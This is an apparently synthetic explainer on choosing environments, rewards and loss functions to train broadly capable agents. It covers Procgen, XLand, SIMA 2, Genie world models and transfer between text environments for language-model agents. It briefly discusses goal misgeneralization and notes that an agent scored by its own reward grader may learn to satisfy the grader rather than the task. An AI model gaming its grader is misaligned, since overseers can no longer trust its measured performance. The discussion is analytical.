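# Choosing environments and loss functions to train broadly capable agents

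## What environments, rewards and loss functions are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in some setting, receives a number that scores what happened, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play video games, control robots and, more recently, do office and programming work on a computer.

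An agent trained this way gets good at what its setting requires and its score rewards, which is often narrower than its designers hoped. A program that has run one maze ten million times may be unable to solve a second. How broadly capable an agent becomes depends a good deal on how the designers set up the training, and a few terms, most of them used across the field, make those decisions easier to discuss.

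### The agent and its environment

An environment is the set of rules an agent interacts with. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard description, a Markov decision process, which has five parts: the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function that returns a number for what happened at a step, and a distribution of starting states. In chess, the state is the position, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

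In many environments, the agent observes only part of the state. A poker player can't see the other players' hands, and a robot's camera can't see behind a wall. The description of such an environment also needs an observation function, which determines what information the agent receives in each state.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. It is written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning changes the network's parameters. A single observation may leave out something important from earlier in the episode (one run from a starting state to an end), so a policy can also take in the episode's history.

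The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. One reason to discount rewards is that their plain sum may grow without limit when an episode has no fixed end. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent benefits from planning. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than one percent of the same reward now.

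### Levels, tasks and the training distribution

Most environments that researchers use to study breadth come in many versions. A level is one version, such as a single maze layout. A task is a goal set in an environment, with a starting state and a test of success. One environment can hold many tasks, such as boiling an egg and washing a plate in the same simulated kitchen. The training distribution, written D below, describes how often each level, task or environment appears in training.

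Kirk and colleagues call whatever picks out a level its "context". It might be a random seed or a list of settings, and it stays fixed for the whole episode. If V_ℓ(π) is the expected return of policy π on level ℓ, the expected return over the distribution is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim D}\left[V_\ell(\pi)\right]$$

The agent plays many randomly drawn levels, and its score is the average return. Procgen, a suite of video games that OpenAI built to study generalization, works this way. Researchers usually train an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game, then test it on levels drawn from everything the game's generator can produce. The generalization gap is the difference between the training average and the test average. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that presses buttons at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues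 therefore recommend looking at test performance first.

Average return has a weakness of its own. A return of 2 is perfect on a level where nobody could get more than 2, and dismal on a level that offers 50. Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best that any policy could do on the same level:

$$\text{Regret}_\ell(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\ell(\pi') - V_\ell(\pi)$$

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition when describing methods that search for the levels on which an agent has the most left to learn. Those methods have to estimate the first term, the best achievable return, because nobody knows it outside toy problems.

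### Reward, objective and loss

People who train agents often don't distinguish between environments, rewards and loss functions. Cornelisse (2026), in *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute*, lists "a clearly specified objective" among the things reinforcement learning needs and explains it as the reward function. This shorthand is harmless when there is one environment and one goal, but with many environments it makes it easy to overlook decisions that somebody has to make.

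The reward is part of the environment. In Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game built for research by Matthews and colleagues, the agent earns reward the first time in an episode that it completes each of a list of achievements, such as placing a stone or entering the dungeon. It also earns 0.1 for each point of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. The designers first tried a flat reward of 1 per achievement, but agents that entered the dungeon soon died, and they learned to stay out. The designers then sorted the achievements into four grades worth 1, 3, 5 and 8, which made the dangerous floors worth entering despite the risk.

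The objective is the overall quantity that training is meant to maximize or minimize, and the designer builds it from rewards. J(π) above is one example. It includes a discount factor and an average over levels. There are several other ways to combine environments, such as maximizing the result on the worst level, and they have different consequences. A designer can change any of these choices without changing the reward Craftax gives for placing a stone.

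The loss function is a third thing, and it exists for a mechanical reason. A neural network learns by gradient descent: the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would change some quantity, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. That calculation does not normally run through the code of a game. The training program therefore needs a substitute that it can differentiate, computed from the actions the agent took. In its simplest form, for N recorded actions and a network with parameters θ, the loss is

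$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A_i, the advantage of action i, is how much better the outcome after the action was than a second estimate, usually from another part of the network, had predicted. Lowering this loss makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes the core of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, this way. PPO also limits how much one update can gain by moving the policy far from its previous version.

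Rewards enter the formula only through the weights A_i, the advantages. Advantages measure actions against the agent's own current standard, so the loss can stay near zero while the return climbs steeply. This surprises people from other kinds of machine learning, where a falling loss means a better model. One has to look at the return to see whether an agent is improving, and at its return on levels it never trained on to see whether it is improving broadly.

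### A door at the end of a corridor

One example of an environment is a corridor of nine cells with a door. The agent starts in the middle, in cell 5, and can step left or right. It observes the whole corridor, including the door. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward, and the episode ends after 20 steps if the agent hasn't reached the door. The discount factor is 0.9.

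Suppose first that the door is always at the right end. The agent reaches it in four steps, the reward arrives at t = 3, and the return is 0.9³ = 0.729, the maximum possible. The policies "go right" and "find the door and walk to it" both earn this return, so both have zero regret. They behave identically on every training level, so the reward does not distinguish them. If anything, "go right" is easier to learn, since it doesn't require the network to use its observations.

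Now let the door appear at the left end half of the time.

| Policy | Return, door on right | Return, door on left | Average return | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.729 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Find the door and walk to it | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |

The designer has made looking for the door necessary without changing the reward. The reward was already correct, since the agent received it for reaching the door, but in the original levels a cruder habit happened to earn just as much. When an agent carries such a habit into new settings and pursues it competently there, this is called goal misgeneralization.

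If the door is on the left in only one level out of a hundred, "go right" averages 0.722, one percent below the optimal 0.729, so training gets little signal to correct it. The regret on that one level is still 0.729, which is why some methods choose levels by their regret instead of relying on the average.

The corridor becomes harder if the agent can observe the door only when standing in the doorway. With the door equally likely at either end, the best policy is to walk to one end and, if there is no door, walk to the other. This takes memory, because the agent passes through the same cells in both directions and must remember which end it has tried. If it tries the right end first, it needs twelve steps to reach a door on the left, and the return drops to 0.9¹¹, about 0.314. Its regret on that level is 0.415, although no policy could do better on average without knowing in advance where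 the door is. High regret can therefore mean either that the agent still has something to learn or that doing well on the level requires information the agent cannot have.

### Three tests of breadth

An agent that finds the door at either end has passed the easiest test of breadth, which is playing new levels of a known game. The rules and the goal stay the same and only the layout changes. Procgen applies this test, which researchers long neglected. Kirk and colleagues point out that much research trained and tested agents on exactly the same environment, and that the resulting policies often failed when the game started from a different random seed.

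A harder test sets new goals under rules the agent already knows. The corridor now also has a window, and the agent is told to go to it. The reward function changes, so the agent needs some way of knowing which goal applies. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to receive its destination as an input because the destination determines what counts as success on a given trip. In 2021 they listed variation in the reward function among the areas that lacked good benchmarks.

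The broadest test puts the agent in an environment with new rules. For example, the corridor floor might be ice, so that each step carries the agent two cells, or the controls might be reversed. *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on how exploration during training helps generalization, uses the same formal framework as Kirk and colleagues and notes that a change of task can alter the environment's dynamics as well as its reward. Robots face this kind of change whenever they move from a simulator to a real floor. But the framework keeps the set of available actions constant, and a very unfamiliar environment may change that too. A network with outputs for "left" and "right" has no output for "open the file". Agents built on language models avoid much of this problem because they read text and write text or code, which they can do in a game, a spreadsheet or a database. Researchers can therefore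 keep whole environments out of training, called held-out environments, and measure how much of the agent's ability carries over to them.

More variety in training may not always help with all three tests. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports experiments in which training on levels outside the set the designers cared about could lead the agent to a different policy from the best one for that set. Kirk and colleagues make the more general point that a method that improves generalization in some settings may harm it in others. Breadth is always relative to some range of settings, which somebody has to specify.

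### One game and many kinds of work

Craftax shows how far training in a single environment can go. The game has nine floors, generated afresh for every episode. Its symbolic version gives the agent 8,268 numbers at each step and accepts 43 actions. In November 2025 the best agent averaged only 18% of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025). In September 2026 Cornelisse reported a policy with a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It makes armor, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the fire realm on dungeon level 6. The network has 14 million parameters, small by current standards, and it began with no knowledge of the game, which is a severe handicap. When Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes, it never reached 53 of the 67 achievements she counts.

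The training took 20 billion steps. Matthews and colleagues say they play at roughly five steps per second, a pace at which 20 billion steps would take more than 120 years of continuous play. One of them, who knew the mechanics thoroughly and could pause to think before every move, completed all the achievements after about five hours of play. The policy learned to play Craftax, and it can handle new worlds because every episode brings one, but it has no input through which it could receive a request to edit a video.

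At the other end are general-purpose agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to measure how general they are. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most are past work by professional freelancers, and the median project took a human 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent's automation rate, the share of projects that pass, was 2.5%.

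Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model at 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the preceding Fable 5.1.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 71% in Craftax, which is a fraction of the points in one game. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment on training environments. A language model learns from an enormous body of text before any reinforcement learning, and companies do not publish full lists of the environments they use afterwards, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 41.3% those environments contributed or how different the test projects are from them. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded some kinds of work from the index, such as work that requires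 talking to a client. Results were less favorable on a different sample of real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Still, the difference in kind is clear, and general agents can now play games too. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of a Google model a single instruction, to defeat the game's final boss, the Ender Dragon. Nobody had built the agents for Minecraft. They controlled their characters by writing 2,783 programs, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They had presumably learned a good deal from what people have written about Minecraft, an advantage the Craftax policy did not have in its own game.

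Training a broadly capable agent requires four choices: which environments to use, how often to train in each, what reward each gives, and what loss function to use to update the network from the agent's experience. These choices are hard to make separately. For example, Craftax includes dungeon floors, but agents learned to avoid them when every achievement earned the same reward.

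## Building a varied space of simulated worlds and games

Training an agent to handle unfamiliar levels takes more levels than a designer can draw by hand, so most designers use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed by following rules the designer wrote. In a platform game, the rules might cover how many sections a level has, how high its walls are and how often monsters appear. The choice of what to vary and what to keep fixed matters at least as much as the number of levels.

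### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduces CoinRun, a platform game built to measure how many training levels an agent needs before it learns the game instead of memorizing the levels. A character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns a fixed reward for collecting a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode with no reward.

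The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new random level every episode, about two million in all. Afterwards, all nine played new levels from the same generator with no further training. These are the results for the stronger of the two networks the researchers tried, averaged over five runs:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
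|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| New level every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels almost never failed on those levels, but it failed on a third of new ones. With 8,000 training levels, the gap between the two failure rates fell below one percentage point. A smaller network, of a type researchers often used for Atari games, solved only 90% of new levels even when every training level was new. More levels could not improve that result because the network itself was the limit.

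The number also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, an agent with 16,000 training mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The agent needed 64,000 mazes to bring the gap under one percentage point. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered across platforms, scores on the training levels fell and then rose as the number of levels grew. Agents averaged 14.0 points with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600, and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Presumably the agent can memorize 100 levels but not 1,600. With a much larger supply, it learns general skills that also help on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues credit the random generator's mix of easy and hard levels, which works as an unplanned curriculum.

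Changes to the training method also helped. Agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels did better on new levels when the researchers covered random patches of the image, added a penalty on large network weights to the loss, or sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. Random actions helped the most.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, training a separate agent on each. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In another experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels and moved on only after a success, as people do in many video games. Most became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels shuffled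 showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

But the number of levels doesn't measure how different they are. CoinRun has about four billion seeds, and all of them put the coin at the far right, so an agent won't learn to look for it however many levels it trains on (researchers later moved the coin, and the results are an example of goal misgeneralization). Cobbe and colleagues also cite Justesen and others, who found that agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

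### What makes up an XLand task

Each Procgen game has one goal. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a space called XLand in which the goal varies too. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define an XLand task as a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the agent's co-players:

$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1, \dots, g_n),\ (\pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)\big)$$

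The world w is a three-dimensional arena of tiles and ramps. It contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each black, purple or yellow. Up to three players start at given positions, and each has one gadget. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget makes an object or player vanish for three seconds and then reappear where it started. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed.

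Co-players count as part of the task because they change what the agent should do. Suppose the goal is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the other player grabs the purple one and runs off, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the other player tags the agent on sight, the agent may have to hide or tag that player first.

Goals use a small vocabulary. A relation such as near, on, see or hold connects players, objects and floors, and is either true or false at any moment. The designers join relations with "and" into lists, then join the lists with "or". Stooke and colleagues give an example that uses four relations:

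- φ₁: I hold a purple sphere
- φ₂: I am near a yellow sphere
- φ₃: I see an opponent
- φ₄: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

The goal g and its reward r in state s are

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

$$r(s) = \max\big\{\min(\phi_1, \phi_2),\ \min(\phi_2, \phi_3, \phi_4)\big\}$$

Each φ is 1 when true and 0 when false. The minimum over a list is 1 only if every φ in it is true, and the maximum over the lists is 1 if at least one list is entirely true. An agent that stands next to the yellow sphere and watches an empty-handed opponent therefore earns 1 at every step. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, the reward stops unless the agent is holding a purple sphere and stays close. An agent that takes 300 steps to satisfy the goal and then keeps it satisfied has an undiscounted return of 600.

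The agent observes its own goal and a first-person view of the world. It doesn't observe the other players' goals or the reward, so it has to recognize for itself when it has succeeded.

### Vast, smooth and consistent

Stooke and colleagues wanted a space too large to memorize. They estimate that a nine-by-nine grid of tiles alone allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. If each goal has three lists of three relations, chosen from about 200, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Much of this variety is repetition, though. For example, replacing purple with yellow throughout a goal makes a new game, but the designers assume that such recoloring barely changes a game's difficulty.

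They also wanted the space to be smooth, meaning that a small edit to a task changes its difficulty only slightly. An agent learns little from tasks it always fails or always solves. If the space is smooth, a training program that has found a useful task can look for more nearby. To check the worlds, Stooke and colleagues applied up to 30 small edits to each layout in a set and measured how the lengths of the shortest paths changed. The changes stayed within a limit proportional to the size of the edit. For games, they considered the share of all combinations of true and false relations in which nobody earns a reward. If an edit to one player's goal alters the reward in 1% of the combinations, that share can change by at most one percentage point.

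These measurements describe the parts of a task, and an agent may find the whole much harder than the parts suggest. For example, the second measure treats "near the yellow sphere" as equally demanding whether the sphere is at the player's feet or on top of a tower. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) says that when several players interact, small changes to the components can sometimes change the challenge a great deal, which DeepMind regards as good for training. The case for smoothness is therefore weaker for whole tasks than for layouts and goals.

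Finally, the space is consistent. The controls, observation format, gadgets and physics are the same in every task, so what the agent learns about climbing a ramp in one task holds in the others, and a single network can play all of them.

### What the XLand agents could do

Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the one before. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion steps. That much play would take about 845 years at normal speed. They found that variety alone was not enough, because reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed. They had to keep adjusting the tasks to the agent's ability.

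The researchers then tested the agents on games and worlds they had kept out of training. The agents earned some reward in every procedurally generated test task except for a handful that were impossible even for a human. This is a low standard, since it requires only one rewarded step out of 900, and DeepMind also tracked percentiles of a normalized score. The results on games that people wrote by hand for the test are more impressive. Stooke and colleagues report good performance on hide and seek, capture the flag and tag. In one match of capture the flag, the agent carried its opponent's cube back to its own base, where it began to earn reward. The opponent later tagged it and took the cube back.

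In unfamiliar tasks, the agents often relied on trial and error, moving objects around until they recognized that the goal held, then stopping. Sometimes they built a ramp out of objects to reach a higher floor. DeepMind cautions that such behavior often looked accidental, although it occurred consistently. Trial and error is sensible in XLand because a wrong move rarely does any harm and the agent can usually see whether its goal holds, but it would be a poor habit in a game where mistakes are fatal.

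The agents also made a good starting point for further training. Their scores rose dramatically after 100 million steps of training on a new task, which took about 30 minutes. Agents trained on the same tasks from scratch often failed completely. The extra training amounted to 0.05% of the pretrained agents' original training, so they must have already learned much of what they needed.

### New games, familiar words

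Stooke and colleagues call their agents "generally capable across this vast space and beyond", but the evidence for "beyond" is thin. In a simple version of capture the flag, one player's goal is "the black cube is on the blue floor and not on the red floor", and the other player's goal is the reverse. The agents had not met this game, but it consists of the same relations, objects and floors as their training goals. The goals in hide and seek are even shorter, with one player trying to see the other and the other trying not to be seen.

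XLand therefore covers two of the three tests of breadth described earlier, new levels and new goals. It leaves out new rules. No test changed the controls, altered gravity or introduced a fifth shape. The vocabulary also excludes many ordinary games. Because the reward depends only on the current state, no goal can require a player to visit the red floor before the blue one, or to pick up a cube exactly three times. (DeepMind's later XLand 2.0 added rules that vary from task to task.)

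Even so, breadth within one family of tasks was an advance, because most game-playing agents of the time could handle a new map or opponent but not a new goal. DeepMind's own summary was more careful and fairly described the agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space".

### Games from many studios

One way to vary the rules is to use games from different studios. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky and Valheim. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model. It watches the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements, so the researchers can put it in a new game without changing its inputs or outputs. It learned first by imitating recorded human play, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

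The researchers held out two games for testing, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. In both games, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. The tasks were difficult for people too. Those who knew video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first attempt at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

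Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called the result interesting in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. It is hard to tell how much of SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA 1 came from the training games, because SIMA 1 did not include Gemini, which had already been trained on plenty of text about Minecraft. ASKA is a better test in this respect because it came out only in 2024. Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without the game training, the small Gemini model used to make SIMA 2 succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one succeeded on 7.0%.

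The training also reduced performance outside games. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. Bolton and colleagues consider these losses modest. For a designer who wants broad competence, however, the drop in science seems a large sacrifice for skill at games such as Valheim.

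### Worlds without a game engine

Licensing games one at a time is slow, and the supply is limited. One way around this is to generate environments with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the player will see next from past events and the player's actions. Google DeepMind (2024) presented its Genie 2 model as a source of unlimited training environments, but according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, its worlds lasted 20 seconds at most and did not run in real time. Genie 3, which followed in 2025, turns a text description into a world that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse at 24 frames per second. According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at a machine learning conference, these worlds stay consistent for several minutes.

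A designer using Genie can create a candy store or a forest with a one-sentence description, without writing rules for water or rolling balls. One of Genie's researchers explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the model simulates these without a game engine. The variety is therefore much greater than in XLand, where somebody had to program every shape.

Without a game engine, no program can look up whether the agent has succeeded. In the research simulators that SIMA 2 trained in, a program can check the position of a cube. Commercial games rarely expose this information, so Bolton and colleagues wrote programs that read text on the screen, or asked five people to judge each recording. The researchers tightened some of these programs to require that the text stay up for several seconds, so that an agent passing through the right menu by chance would not count as successful. Genie 3 keeps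 no list of objects that a program could check, and Google said in a statement quoted by TechRepublic that "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal".

Bolton and colleagues used one copy of Gemini to propose tasks that seemed achievable from SIMA 2's current position. They used another to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. They had adjusted this grader's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

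The researchers first tried this in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, as scored by the grader that also supplied its reward. By the end it passed all of them, and its average score had overtaken that of experienced human players. Because the same grader supplied both the scores and the reward, we can't tell from them whether the agent got better at ASKA or at satisfying the grader. As a second check, after a longer run with tasks that Gemini proposed, the researchers gave the agent instructions by hand and watched how far it got in the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

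The agent trained in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and the researchers then tested it in natural scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out tasks. This is good early evidence of transfer between generated worlds, but the tasks were fairly simple, mostly navigation, and the grader's score is the only measure in this experiment.

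Generated worlds are also slow. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core, while Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second and has to run a large neural network for each frame. Training agents in such worlds at XLand's scale would be very expensive.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version in October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Users can add characters or change the weather by typing while the world runs, and other Gemini models help to keep the world coherent (Google DeepMind, *Genie 4* product page). An agent's designer could use such edits to make a task slightly harder without starting again.

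*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details in Genie 4 can still drift over time, and gives the example of a castle that has grown an extra tower by the time the visitor returns. Drift makes the reward even less reliable. If an agent's task is to return to a red door and the door has vanished, even a perfect grader would have to mark the attempt as a failure, and training would discourage whatever the agent did to get there.

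## Which environments give language-model agents skills that transfer

Because language-model agents work through text, researchers can train one in an online shop and test it on a calendar with quite different rules. Training in one environment sometimes improves an agent's performance on tasks it never practiced and sometimes worsens it.

### Attempts, tasks and environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) complain in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different practices. The first is adding trajectories, which are records of attempts, while the tasks and rules stay the same. The second is adding tasks, meaning new goals, constraints or starting states under the same rules. The third is adding environments, which means changing the rules that determine what actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent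 observes or what feedback it gets.

In Calendar Gym, for example, which the company Turing built to test scheduling, an agent books meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars. Recording another thousand attempts at the same bookings would add trajectories, while asking the agent to find an hour when four people are free would add a task. Switching to a calendar whose tools have different names and which rejects bookings without an approval code would add an environment.

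A new task can be hard for an agent even when the environment's rules stay the same. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents in Calendar Gym succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a test of whether two environments E and E′ really differ:

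$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here z is the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over H steps, Π is a set of policies used as probes, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If d is zero, no probe reveals a difference between the environments, and the second one adds nothing even if its code looks different. A distance above zero is weaker evidence that the second environment adds something, because changing only the date format in a calendar would also produce one. Someone still has to judge which differences matter.

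One position paper argues for adding environments because training on many tasks in one environment optimizes performance in that environment, and nothing in the objective rewards adapting to another. It acknowledges that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will only ever work in one stable application. This seems right, but experiments are needed to show how much environments with new rules help.

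### Environments written as code and environments simulated by a model

Writing new environments by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the work in two ways, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls symbolic and neural synthesis. In symbolic synthesis, a program, often written by a language model, holds the state and applies the rules. In neural synthesis, a model predicts what the environment would return, much as Genie does with images.

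A designer can test an environment written in code, rerun it exactly and change one rule at a time. A language model acting as a simulator can imitate software that nobody has a copy of, but its responses may be inconsistent. The two also combine well. In a simulated online shop, for example, code can enforce the rules while a language model generates the products. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but methods for measuring its diversity, complexity and fidelity need much more research.

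The largest test of simulation is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other software. When an agent types a command, the model predicts what the terminal would print. On a 100-point scale that compares predictions with real outputs, the larger model averaged 58.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search results were the hardest to predict, and no model scored above 38 on them.

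The team then used the larger model to simulate tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. They started from a small set of real recordings, varied the files and accounts, and rewrote the requests to create 4,000 simulated environments. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in these and tested it on two benchmarks of OpenClaw-style work. For comparison, they repeated the training with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator, a general model not specially trained for that role.

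| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with Qwen3.6-Plus as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The weaker simulator produced almost no gain, so the quality of the simulation matters a great deal. But the result is limited evidence of transfer, because the agent practiced and was tested on OpenClaw-style tasks. OpenClaw was new only to the simulator. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, most of the 4,000 environments are new tasks under familiar rules.

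In another experiment, the Qwen Team instructed a simulator to make tasks harder by returning occasional errors, splitting results across pages and withholding part of an answer. Training without these instructions slightly lowered an agent's success rate on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%, while training with them raised it to 36.1%. On MCPMark, another tool-use benchmark, the rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without the instructions and to 33.8% with them. The instructions also specified the final state that each task required, so part of the gain may come from more accurate simulation rather than the added obstacles.

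For search, the team used the simulator to generate fictional worlds, such as one with a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, so the agent could not answer from memory. The simulated search results gave only hints, and the agent had to open the pages to get full answers. On WideSearch, a benchmark of real web research, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The agent trained in simulation had learned to open about four pages per attempt, compared with only 1.5 for the other agent. The difference in scores may not be due to simulated search alone, because a live search engine can't answer questions about a fictional world, so the two agents presumably trained on different questions.

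Learning to predict an environment may help an agent even if it never uses the simulator. After a 35-billion-parameter model was trained only to predict what software would return, with no tool calls, its success rate as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its score on a function-calling benchmark rose from 62.3 to 71.3, although the training included no function-calling data. When it explicitly predicted the terminal's response before acting, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

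### Training in one environment and testing in the others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a more direct test of transfer between different rules. They took Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained it by reinforcement learning in one of four text environments, and tested it in the others:

- WebShop is a simulated online shop, where the agent looks for a product that matches a request.
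- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target on a grid without getting it stuck.
- ALFWorld sets household chores, with actions such as "open fridge" and "take apple".
- SciWorld is a simulated laboratory that works much like ALFWorld but has more actions and longer procedures.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so the researchers first trained it there for 20 steps. This produced the first of their two starting checkpoints (saved copies of the model). They then trained it for 150 steps in one environment, repeated each run three times, and averaged the last four checkpoints. SciWorld, where results stayed near zero, is missing from this comparison.

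| Training environment | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop | Success in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training in ALFWorld raised success there by 47.2 points but cut success in WebShop by more than half. Training in WebShop reduced success in ALFWorld by a similar amount. The model had gained its WebShop skill only 20 training steps earlier, which may have made that skill easy to lose, but WebShop training also reduced the model's skill in ALFWorld, where it had not yet trained.

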